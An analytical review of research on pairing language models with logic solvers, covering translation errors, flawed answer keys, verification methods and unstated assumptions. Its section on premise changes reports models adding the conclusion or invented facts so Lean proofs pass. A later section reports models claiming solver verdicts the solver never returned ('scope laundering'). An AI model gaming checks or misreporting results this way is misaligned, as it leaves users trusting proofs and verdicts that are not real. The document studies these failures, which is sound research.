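In August 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that SymbolLKG, the system that chooses a solver for each question, averaged 78.7% accuracy on five datasets, against 74.5% for Logic-LM and 69.6% for chain of thought. SymbolLKG ran on Llama 3.3, but the figures for the other two methods are identical to the GPT-4 results that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, so the comparison can't show whether a current model needs a solver. Even against these 2023 results, SymbolLKG scored lower than Logic-LM on FOLIO and ProofWriter. Its largest leads over Logic-LM were on PrOntoQA, with 100% against 83.2%, and on the law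 school questions, with 57.9% against 43.0%.

Fan and colleagues also tested questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, which is closer to ordinary evidence aggregation. On one such set, HotpotQA, SymbolLKG gave exactly the right answer 73.8% of the time, against 62.7% for the best competing method. But here a language model wrote the answer from the extracted facts and the original text, so the gain is evidence for better retrieval and doesn't show what a solver contributes.

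None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. The trend suggests that these models would gain little from a solver on standard puzzles and short deductions, but it is still unclear how large a puzzle they can solve without one.

### Right answers, valid steps and true facts

Final accuracy, the validity of steps and the truth of intermediate facts are different measures, but papers about solvers often present higher accuracy as a reduction in hallucination. Final accuracy is the share of answers that match the answer key. A step is valid if it follows from the statements it relies on. When the evidence has been supplied, an intermediate fact counts as true if that evidence supports it. Only this last measure captures invented and misstated facts.

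A model can gain accuracy by adding a fact that is not in the premises. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) describes a FOLIO question about the tennis player Novak Djokovic. With ordinary chain of thought, models tended to add that Djokovic is famous and an athlete, which is true but not stated in the premises. Nguyen and colleagues think this helps to explain why chain of thought did better on FOLIO than their method, which makes the model cite a numbered rule for each step. If they are right, part of chain of thought's score on FOLIO comes from hallucinations in this report's sense. They give the case as an illustration and do not count how often this happens.

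Accuracy can also stay the same while unsupported conclusions become rarer. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about as accurate on FOLIO with LINC as with chain of thought, but made different errors. With LINC, its "true" and "false" answers were right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. It also gave those answers less often, on 41% of the problems instead of 59%. These figures imply that it wrongly answered "true" or "false" on about 3% of all problems with LINC and 11% with chain of thought.

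But LINC found only 60% of the answers that really were true or false, while chain of thought found 75%. For someone deciding whether a pump is under recall, having fewer unsupported conclusions might be worth missing more answers. LINC's result is the best early evidence that a solver reduces unsupported conclusions, though it comes from one old model and 182 problems.

Olausson and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the translations often lost information but rarely added false information. This claim about intermediate facts is encouraging, but they give no rate for it. They also did not count invented facts in the chains of thought, so the two methods cannot be compared on this measure.

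Higher accuracy can come with more wrong definite verdicts, as it did in the mixed system. Canoğlu and Qara found that the share of false statements labelled true rose from 2.7% to 6.0% after the prover took over the uncertain cases. Of the 52 verdicts that the prover changed to a wrong label, 41 came from translations that contradicted themselves. Checking that the premises are consistent before using them should prevent many of these errors.

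Canoğlu and Qara also checked whether individual steps were valid. The models proposed an average of 4.4 steps per problem, and the prover confirmed 93% of them. On FOLIO, the model's own verdict was right 87.4% of the time when the prover confirmed every step and 78.5% when it confirmed only some. A step the prover rejects may still be valid, because the translation may be wrong. The prover rejected 2.8% of the simplest steps, which apply a single if-then rule, but over 20% of steps that only rephrase a statement or combine several inferences.

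This check would catch the invented month in the pump example, since neither document entails it. But Canoğlu and Qara do not report how many of the rejected steps contained invented facts rather than bad inferences or bad translations.

*GRACE* examined intermediate facts directly by having people label each step against supplied passages, but it did not test a solver. The nearest equivalent for solvers is to compare a model's formulas with the correct ones. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes a small model trained to use a solver on logic puzzles. The model answered 97.2% of the puzzles correctly, but its formulas were logically equivalent to the correct ones in only 94.0%. When training no longer rewarded equivalence, these figures fell to 91.2% and 80.6%, so the model answered at least one puzzle in ten correctly despite writing wrong formulas.

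This measure is partial too, because it doesn't distinguish between missing, misstated and invented facts. The score also depends heavily on the type of problem. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 0.963 out of 1 for translating constraints on one benchmark and 0.324 on another.

In Ishay and Lee's system, 5.1% of the solver results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, compared with 37.3% for DeepSeek V3. After revisions, only 18 of the reasoning models' 258 faulty programs for the grid puzzles and Sudoku variants still had syntax errors, while 127 ran normally but produced a wrong solution that a user would have no obvious reason to doubt.

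## Errors that enter when text is translated into logic

A solver can produce a false recall and a valid proof of it. This happens if the model that translates document A leaves out the month:

> Document A: ∀x (Leeds(x) → Recalled(x))
>
> Document B: Leeds(p7)

The rule now covers every pump from the Leeds plant. The solver returns "unsat" when it adds ¬Recalled(p7) and "sat" when it adds Recalled(p7), so the pipeline reports that pump 7 is recalled. No error message appears, because the formulas are syntactically valid and consistent. The unsupported claim is now in the premises instead of the conclusion, and the solver can't check the premises against document A because it never receives the original wording.

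### Types of translation error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into mistranslation, omission, fabrication and contradiction. The mistranslations come from earlier catalogues, one of which covers 604,000 wrong answers by logic students, so people make these mistakes too. The table applies the main types to the pump, with one error in each row and the rest of the translation correct.

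| Error | Faulty formula | Meaning | Result for pump 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | ∀x (Leeds(x) ∧ March(x) ∧ Recalled(x)) | everything is a recalled March product from Leeds | recalled |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (Leeds(x) ∧ March(x) → Recalled(x)) | the rule holds for at least one thing | undetermined |
| Wrong scope | (∀x (Leeds(x) ∧ March(x))) → ∀x Recalled(x) | if everything comes from Leeds in March, everything is recalled | undetermined |
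| Wrong direction | ∀x (Recalled(x) → Leeds(x) ∧ March(x)) | only March pumps from Leeds are recalled | undetermined |
| Dropped condition | ∀x (Leeds(x) → Recalled(x)) | every Leeds pump is recalled | recalled |
| Omitted premise | no formula for document B | | undetermined |
| Fabricated premise | March(p7) | pump 7 dates from March | recalled |
| Conclusion as premise | Recalled(p7) | pump 7 is recalled | recalled |
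| Induced contradiction | ¬Leeds(p7), next to Leeds(p7) | pump 7 both is and is not from Leeds | both tests return "unsat" |

Four of these errors produce a false recall. Another four give the correct answer, "undetermined", but only by accident. If document B also gave March as the month, the recall would apply to pump 7, but a solver using any of those four translations would still report "undetermined". A pipeline that runs both tests would detect the contradiction, but one that runs only the entailment test would report a recall.

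A test that scores only the verdict would therefore miss half of the errors that leave the premises consistent. FOLIO's original translation test worked this way. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* that such a test can give the same score to a translation with one wrong formula and one with every formula wrong.

Quantifiers are easy to get wrong because English often leaves them out. "A turtle has a shell" is about all turtles, while "A child plays with a toy" is probably about one child. The annotation guidelines for MALLS, a collection of 28,000 sentences and formulas written by GPT-4, allow either ∀ or ∃ when a sentence has no word like "every" or "some". For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", they accept ∃x (Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)). This formula is true if at least one thing in the world is not a turtle.

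Predicates have to match across documents, and the choice of predicates also limits what a formula can express. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". A translator can use a relation between a student and an exam, Passed(x, y), or a property of the student, PassedSomeExam(x). Both are accurate, but the second cannot record which exam a student passed. The survey found no work that directly evaluates the choice of predicates.

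### Wrong formulas in the answer keys

Current models translate single sentences fairly well when they receive a list of predicates with their meanings. Given such a list, o3-mini wrote a formula equivalent to the reference for about 80% of the FOLIO sentences that Brunello, Geatti and colleagues tested. But a conclusion usually depends on several sentences. FOLIO's stories have about six premises each, and if every premise independently had an 80% chance of a correct translation, all six would be correct only about 26% of the time. A wrong formula doesn't always affect the answer, so accuracy on the final question can be much higher.

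The reference formulas are themselves unreliable. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 FOLIO entries by hand (73 whole stories and 202 single conclusions). Although experts had written the formulas, 117 entries (42.5%) contained wrong ones. In 88 of these, the formula was grammatical but had the wrong meaning. The English in 49 of the 275 entries, including some of the 117, allowed more than one reasonable translation.

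Correcting the references raised the measured accuracy of Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, from 50.9% to 74.2%, so much of the apparent model error was error in the references. The model still got about one in six of the unambiguous entries wrong (82.7% accuracy).

Brunello and colleagues also corrected 17 of the answer labels, about 8%. Differences of two or three points on FOLIO therefore deserve little weight, including some of those between solvers and chain of thought in the previous section.

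### One pass or two

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether language models change the premises to make a proof work. They gave 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write both the formulas and the proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A model that can't find a proof could add a premise that makes one possible, and Lean would accept the result. Kim and colleagues call this "gaming" and define it by its effect, without attributing any intention to the model.

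In the first part of the experiment, the model wrote the formulas and the proof in a single pass. In some runs it could choose its verdict. In others it had to prove the statement true and, separately, prove it false, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs, so if both succeed, at least one translation is wrong.

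Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the outputs, and there was little sign of forced proofs. When the models could choose what to prove, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were right. When they were told what to prove, they reported failure on 40% to 76% of the problems, often correctly, because many of the requested proofs do not exist. After Kim and colleagues removed faulty problems, at most four FOLIO problems in any setting had proofs in both directions. For Multi-LogiEval, the figure was 3 to 11 out of 100, partly because some of its questions are ambiguous.

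The hint may have had some effect, though the numbers are small. Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge the formulas behind 124 wrong verdicts. It found unfaithful formulas in 17 of the 49 cases with the hint and 12 of the 75 without it.

Claude rated the formulas in the other 95 cases as faithful, but a valid proof from faithful formulas cannot support a wrong verdict. The error in those cases may be in the answer key, in Claude's judgement, or in the model's report of what it had proved.

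The second part of the experiment separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the formulas, with a placeholder for the proof. In a new request, it received these formulas and the original text, with instructions to write the proof without changing the premises. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 attempts (three runs of 303 problems). Kim and colleagues excluded two cases that came from faulty problems and classified the rest.

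| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A premise that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Other errors | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |
| Total | 105 |

GPT-5 seems to have added premises mainly after failing to find a proof. On problems where it added premises in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with additions and 1.31 in the rest.

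DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once, but it made errors when translating the text into logic. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place, could not derive a conclusion about an event, and added the conclusion as a premise. It still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion, and answered "true". Its written reasoning had included a remark that this translation would make the proof trivial.

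The answer key also has "true", since most readers know that those Games were in Tokyo (a later section covers such unstated assumptions). But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the assumption into its formulas as if it were part of the premise. A program can catch GPT-5's addition by comparing the formulas before and after the proof, but it would find no change in DeepSeek-R1's. The Claude judge missed this error too. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned a design "by Max" into a design that Max adores, which the judge also missed.

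DeepSeek-R1's mistranslated premises are more worrying for an ordinary solver pipeline than premises a model adds while looking for a proof. A mistranslated premise can enter any pipeline, but in Logic-LM and LINC the solver finds the proof, so the language model can't add premises at that stage.

Kim and colleagues do not report how often DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises, so the evidence that such errors are harder to detect comes mainly from individual cases. They checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six errors that the judge had missed. For FOLIO problems, they compared the formulas with the dataset's own, many of which may be wrong.

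### Error messages and contradiction tests

According to the October survey by Brunello and colleagues, checking a formula's meaning is still an open problem, although checking its form is routine. The usual check on form is a repair step like Logic-LM's, which relies on error messages and so cannot catch mistakes that don't trigger one, such as a month left out of the translation.

In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-4o's logic programs ran, and how often those that ran gave the right answer, on 230 law school questions. Without repairs, 87.8% of the programs ran, and 41% of those were right. With up to two rounds of repair, 97.4% ran and 47% of those were right. Allowing a third round raised the share that ran to 97.8%, but only 37% of those were right. With so few questions, some of that drop may be chance. At every setting, more than half of the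 programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

A successful proof is also weak evidence that the translation is accurate. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) had a model formalise explanations and revise them until a prover accepted them. They checked random samples by hand and found that, without a separate quantifier check, 16% to 38% of DeepSeek-V3's sampled formalisations had quantifier errors, depending on the dataset. Yet removing that check changed the share of explanations the prover accepted by at most three percentage points.

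Quan and colleagues also test whether the premises contradict each other by replacing the conclusion with "False" and asking the prover for a proof. If it finds one, the premises are contradictory, and a language model revises them. A solver can also detect contradictions by checking the premises without a conclusion, and it can often identify the few formulas that conflict.

However, the test catches only contradictions. March(p7) and the rule without the month both pass because they are consistent with both documents. The sources themselves may also contain contradictions. One FOLIO story states that James works in the lab and, in the next premise, that he does not. An accurate translation of that story fails the test, and a model that changes the translation to pass will misstate one of the premises.

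### Translating back into English

A more direct way to check the meaning is to translate the formula back into English and compare it with the source. The faulty rule for document A becomes "Every pump made at the Leeds plant is recalled", and a reader comparing this with the original can see that the month is missing.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates part of the comparison. A model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula into English, and translates that English into a second formula. An SMT solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other is false. If it finds one, a model identifies the step that changed the meaning and redoes it, for up to three rounds.

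They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repairs, the two formulas agreed on 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Repairs raised agreement to 79% to 86%. When GPT-5.2 did the translating and Claude identified the faulty step, agreement reached 91% on traffic rules and 95% on wildlife rules.

Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the solver compares the two formulas only with each other, not with the law. The faulty pump rule would pass because its English version omits the month, so the second formula omits it too and the two are equivalent. If the second and third translations were perfect, the formulas would always agree, however bad the first translation was. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect an omission that both formulas share.

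They therefore used a separate language model to compare the original English with the back-translation. Among the rules that had passed, it classified about 16% of the back-translations as unrelated to the original or in conflict with it. The rate was 1.4 to 2.5 times higher among rules that had failed, so agreement between the formulas is somewhat informative. The 16% is a rough figure because this second model is small and not specialised in legal text.

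Exceptions were among the hardest rules to repair. The back-translation sometimes turned a clause that suspends a duty into a positive statement, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. Other hard rules had nested conditions or numerical limits that depended on something else, and the models often dropped these. Recall notices and contracts contain the same kinds of rules.

Comparing the text and formula in smaller pieces should catch more omissions. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a check for statements about computer code that compares the two versions clause by clause in both directions, instead of asking a model whether they are equivalent overall. On document A, such a check would look for "in March" in the formula and not find it. It would also look in the text for a source for each part of the formula, which should expose an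 invented March(p7).

A language model can also choose which formulas a person should review. Brunello and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the meaning of every predicate and had it label each FOLIO entry as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It labeled about half of the entries as correct, and over 97% of those were correct. A reviewer who started with the other entries could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy after reading about 20% of it, compared with 76% accuracy after reading the same number in random order. These figures assume that the reviewer corrects every error.

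Gemma did much better here than the Claude judge did on the medals problem. The fixed list of meanings may be one reason, since Kim and colleagues let the models invent their own predicates. A company that formalises its own documents can write such a list once and reuse it.

### Several drafts with pruning

Another approach is to produce many translations and discard the ones that are visibly wrong. Draft-and-Prune, which Ni and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the fact that a multiple-choice question has exactly one right option. It works as follows:

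1. The model writes 20 plans in ordinary language, each listing the things involved, their possible values and a way to express every condition.
2. It writes a program from each plan and has up to two rounds to fix syntax errors.
3. The solver tests every answer option against each program.
4. The method discards programs that leave no option or more than one, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

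SatLM treats the same two results as signs of a faulty translation.

With GPT-4, pruning raised accuracy on the law school questions from 45.1% to 78.4%. Voting without pruning gained almost nothing after the first ten drafts. Results for GPT-4o suggest that pruning helps by making a good translation easier to find among the drafts. Only 39% of GPT-4o's individual drafts led to the right answer, but for 84% of the questions at least one of the 20 drafts did.

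Newer models gain less from Draft-and-Prune. With ten drafts, it raised DeepSeek-R1's score to 93.8%, from 83.0% with chain of thought. Kimi K2.5 scored about 95.5% with either method.

Pruning also leaves some wrong formulas in place. In an analysis of 51 questions that GPT-4 still got wrong, the method kept formulas that pointed to a single wrong option on 32. Every surviving draft was wrong on 16 of these, and the wrong drafts outvoted the right ones on the other 16. No draft survived on the remaining 19 questions.

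As with SatLM, assuming a single right answer is a bigger problem for documents. If the options for pump 7 were "recalled" and "not recalled", the method would discard a correct translation as ambiguous and keep one that drops the month or adds March(p7). Pruning would select translations that contain an invented or misstated fact when the documents do not settle the question.

Adding "undetermined" as a third option removes this bias, but also most of the benefit of pruning. Every consistent translation then gives exactly one result, so pruning can discard only contradictory ones. On ProofWriter, which has this third option, Ni and colleagues found the same 98.3% accuracy with and without pruning, though there was little room for improvement. Agreement among separate translations can serve as a filter without this assumption, and a later section reports how well it works.

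Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a language model can misreport the solver's result even when the formulas are right, and that a pipeline avoids this error by using a fixed rule to print the answer.

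## Assumptions that ordinary text leaves unstated

A perfect translation can still prove too little. Suppose that, according to document B, pump 7 "left the Leeds line on 14 March". Nearly every reader would conclude that the recall covers it. The solver receives this:

> Document A: ∀x (Leeds(x) ∧ March(x) → Recalled(x))
>
> Document B: LeftLine(p7, Leeds, 14 March)

Both formulas are faithful, and the solver returns "undetermined". It treats LeftLine, Leeds(x) and March(x) as unrelated names, so it needs a rule that connects them:

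> ∀x (LeftLine(x, Leeds, 14 March) → Leeds(x) ∧ March(x))

This rule is a bridging assumption, an unstated premise needed to get from the text to the conclusion. The reader supplies it from general knowledge about factories, which could not have supplied the missing month in the original example. The reader is probably right, but the rule can fail. The plant might date its pumps by the day assembly began, or pump 7 might have gone back to the line in March for a repair.

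Such gaps may also explain much of GPT-4o's loss of accuracy when it had to translate science questions into Prolog. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from a text's wording and grammar, from implied ones, which require a further step such as applying world knowledge. Implied entailments make up 3.7% to 15.7% of four standard datasets.

### Contract clauses under a strict standard

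The most detailed study of the problem, *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), compares each of 607 real non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements, such as "Receiving Party may create a copy of some Confidential Information in some circumstances". Its labels record whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of this dataset by strict entailment, using the two satisfiability tests that a solver runs. They told annotators to assume no legal knowledge and no common business practice. In one example, a clause limits the recipient to using information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the statement to be tested is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The statement is undetermined under the strict standard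 because the clause does not establish that the agreement states the purpose.

71 labels changed from entailed to undetermined, and 18 from contradicted to undetermined. Another 18 changed from undetermined to a definite label, and two switched between entailed and contradicted. A stricter standard can't explain those last 20 changes, so the old and new annotators must also have disagreed for other reasons, which may also account for some of the 71.

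Some of the missing assumptions may also be elsewhere in the contract. Koreeda and Manning's labels apply to whole contracts, while Wang and colleagues use short passages and leave reasoning across clauses to future work. Koreeda and Manning describe a contract that lets the recipient share information with its "Representatives". The definition that determines whether this includes outside advisers may be pages away. Another clause might well state the purpose of disclosure, too.

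*Know Your Limits* reports 400 relabelled examples in its text, but the totals in its table of label changes add up to 500, and the final dataset has 610. The last two figures are consistent if the researchers added 110 new statements to 500 old ones. They wrote the new statements by rewording undetermined ones so that the clause settles them. The final dataset has 295 undetermined cases out of 610, which matches the 48% that the paper reports for the most common label. The 109 changed labels are 22% of the original examples if there were 500, or 27% if there were 400.

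Two annotators applying the strict definition agreed on 81% of cases, and a logician settled the rest. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were over whether a statement was entailed or undetermined. Although the annotators had training in formal reasoning and used the same definition, they disagreed almost as often as the labels changed when the definition changed.

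Even the strict labels allow some bridging assumptions. In the paper's example of strict entailment, the clause denies "the Recipient" any right to the information and the statement concerns the "Receiving Party", so a solver would need a premise that these are the same party. In another case, the clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed" and the statement is that this may include spoken information. The paper labels this case undetermined, even though many readers would count speech as a way of disclosing something.

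### What the solver gained and lost

Wang and colleagues tested five models with four methods. In the first, the model acts as an LLM judge, using the annotators' guidelines. In the second, it also gives a direct verdict, but with the longer instructions written for formal reasoning. In the third, the model translates the text into formulas and then works out the verdict from them itself. In the fourth, the SMT solver Z3 evaluates the formulas.

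| Model (accuracy, %) | Direct verdict | Direct verdict, longer instructions | Model reasons over formulas | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy is only partly true. Reasoning over formulas beat the direct verdict for three of the five models, and the solver beat the direct verdict only for Claude. With DeepSeek and Llama, the solver scored below the 48% that always answering "undetermined" would achieve.

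Part of the solver's low accuracy comes from code that never worked. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's cases still had no usable program, and these appear to count as errors. Excluding them raises its solver accuracy to about 59%, still below its score for direct verdicts.

The kinds of error matter more here than the totals. The next table gives the two most relevant ones as shares of all cases.

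| Model (% of all cases) | Undetermined, called entailed: direct | Undetermined, called entailed: solver | Entailed, called undetermined: direct | Entailed, called undetermined: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

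With every model, using the solver led to fewer unsupported claims of entailment but more missed entailments. For Claude, this tradeoff looks very good. When Claude answered directly, it labeled about 42% of the undetermined cases as entailed (20.3% of all cases), and using the solver reduced that 42% to about 8%.

For GPT-OSS, one kind of error fell about as much as another rose. Its definite verdicts on undetermined cases, including those wrongly called contradicted, fell from 25.2% of all cases to 8.2%, while its "undetermined" verdicts on cases that the text settles rose from 7.6% to 25.2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on which error is worse.

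Claude's figures should be treated with caution because the solver errors in its breakdown add up to 12.0% of cases, while its accuracy implies 25.5%. Even if all the missing errors were undetermined cases misclassified as entailed, the rate of that error would be 17.4%, still below 20.3%. Llama's figures don't add up either.

A missed entailment can result from a dropped clause or mismatched predicate as well as from a missing assumption. The solver also had more than the contract's text to work from, because the translation prompt told the models to write down assumptions from the legal context as formulas. Some of these had no basis in the contract. For a clause about returning materials on request, one model added permissions and obligations that outlast the agreement. These are fabricated premises like those in the previous section, except that here the prompt had asked for assumptions.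 They probably account for some of the entailments that the solver wrongly reported.

### Verdicts that the solver did not return

All five models scored higher when they reasoned over the formulas than when the solver evaluated them. However, the prompt asked for the result of running the solver, and the models often reported a result that the solver did not return. Typically, the model answered "entailed" or "contradicted" when the solver returned "undetermined". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

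One likely reason is that a language model can read the names in a formula as English. Given LeftLine(p7, Leeds, 14 March), it can infer that the plant made pump 7 in March, although no formula links leaving the line to being made. This would also explain the higher accuracy, because the model can supply what the translation left out. Since the models scored higher than the solver, many of their verdicts that differed from the solver's must have been correct.

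But no proof supports such a verdict. A user who sees formulas followed by "entailed" would assume that the verdict follows from the formulas, and in these cases it does not. The opposite failure, where the model missed a definite verdict that the solver correctly derived, was much rarer, occurring in 0.7% (GPT-OSS) to 4.4% (Claude) of cases.

### Invention or ordinary reading

If document B gives only the date pump 7 left the line, the claim "pump 7 was made in March" may or may not be a hallucination, depending on what counts as support from the evidence.

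On the strict view, filling in an unstated assumption is invention, because the model has added a premise and presented the result as if it came from the documents. Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, call this "assumption injection". Most datasets instead label an inference as correct if typical annotators accept it, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, call "entailment by democracy". That is fine for studying how people use language, but they worry that a model could score well by reproducing people's systematic mistakes.

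The other view is that a reader who can't infer "made" from "left the line" has not understood the document. Researchers built this view into the field's first large test, the 2005 Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge. Its guidelines, which *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces, count a conclusion as entailed if a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true. They allow common knowledge, such as that a country's president is one of its citizens. Christopher Manning, who later co-created ContractNLI, wanted the judges to be careful, reasonably informed people and explicitly not semanticists.

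Background knowledge is also hard to exclude consistently. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, point out that nobody can separate language from shared knowledge such as the calendar. Even the strict reader of document B has to know that 14 March is in March. They also found that the 2005 test set required systems to know the full medical name of mad cow disease, but not that "Teen Spirit" is short for the title of a Nirvana song.

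*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018), a philosophical review, proposes that a text entails whatever a typical member of a chosen group of readers would be justified in inferring from it. The review rejects strict implication as the standard because "There are Algerians in Paris" would then not entail "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could have been in another country. It also rejects probability alone, because someone who enters a raffle with a million tickets will almost certainly lose, yet a text saying that they entered does not entail that they lost.

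This standard distinguishes two versions of the pump question that could both be described as "likely". If the Leeds plant did most of its work in March, concluding that an undated pump was recalled is a guess, as in the raffle ticket example. The pump that left the line on 14 March is more like the example of the Algerians in Paris, at least for readers who know how the plant operates.

Even so, a reader's inference is less stable than a proof. Korman and colleagues note that adding a sentence to a text can remove something it entailed before. If document B also included the sentence "The plant built pump 7 in January and repaired it in March," a reader would drop the earlier conclusion. Assumptions can also become false over time, as in the medals problem in the previous section. "The last summer Olympics were in Tokyo" was a safe assumption in 2022 but has been false since the Paris Games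 of 2024.

Wang and Gilpin accept both standards, describing "two kinds of correctness". They write that the original ContractNLI labels are not errors, because a lawyer could reasonably supply the missing assumptions. This is sensible, but they also attribute those labels to legally trained annotators. According to Koreeda and Manning, a computational linguistics researcher did the labelling with help from two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and paralegals reviewed only the 17 statements. The labels are therefore better evidence of how careful non-lawyers read contracts than of how lawyers do.

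The choice of standard also changes the error rates. GPT-OSS called about 106 undetermined cases entailed in its direct verdicts. The original annotators may also have called up to 71 of these entailed. *Know Your Limits* does not report the overlap, so we can't tell from its results how many of these verdicts an ordinary reader would reject.

Models don't always favour the looser standard, either. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 short problems, many of them built on patterns where formal logic and everyday judgement differ. People conclude "You may have cake" from "You may have cake or fruit", but standard formal systems don't allow it. Those systems also derive "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie" from "You are obliged to tell the truth", an inference people reject. Reasoning models leaned towards the formal answers.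 Even when told to use everyday standards, GPT-OSS-120B followed the formal rule about as often as the everyday one where the two differed.

The same model made many unsupported inferences about contracts. The two results are compatible because Ozeki and colleagues test words like "or" and "may" and deliberately leave out world knowledge. A model can interpret logical words strictly and still add unstated facts about business or factories. The cake example also applies to contracts, which often permit disclosure to "employees or advisers". If a translator writes this as a single permission covering the whole phrase, rather than a permission for each group, the solver cannot derive that disclosure to employees is allowed.

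### Who decides what may be assumed

One option is to let the language model fill the gaps. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose commonsense assumptions and use feedback from the solver to guide the search through them. Their method did considerably better than existing ones on logic problems from which they had removed some commonsense facts. Each of those gaps could be filled correctly, but the gap in the original pump question cannot, and a search for facts that lead to a verdict could easily return March(p7).

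The risk is greater if the model is told which verdict to support. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), a model is given a premise and a claim and writes the unstated premises between them, and a solver then tests for entailment. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) also tells the model whether the relation is entailment or contradiction, and the model writes a premise to justify it. This is a good way to reconstruct what a speaker had in mind, but it is circular as a way to judge evidence, because a model can write a premise to fit either verdict.

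A solver's entailment test can show that the conclusion follows from the premises and the added assumptions, but it gives no reason to accept those assumptions. As *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out, anyone can make any argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion".

*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) instead allows for disagreement about the missing assumptions. It uses a language model to generate many plausible sets of beliefs, runs a solver, and counts a conclusion as true if more people would accept it than reject it. That may suit questions about everyday life, but how the Leeds plant dates its pumps is a matter of fact that most people don't know.

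Wang and colleagues propose that when the solver returns "undetermined", the system would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict and show them to a lawyer. Wang and Gilpin suggest asking the lawyer whether contract law or the context already establishes these assumptions. If the lawyer agrees that it does, they become explicit premises. If not, the case stays undetermined.

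This should work well for the pump that left the line on 14 March. The system would show the rule linking the date a pump leaves the line to its month of manufacture, and someone at the plant could confirm or reject it in a minute. The plant could then reuse the answer for thousands of pumps.

The original question is a harder test because it gives no date. The smallest useful addition is "pump 7 was made in March". If a hurried reviewer finds this plausible and approves it, the model's invention becomes an official premise. The list should therefore separate general rules, which an expert can approve, from facts about a particular pump, which somebody has to look up.

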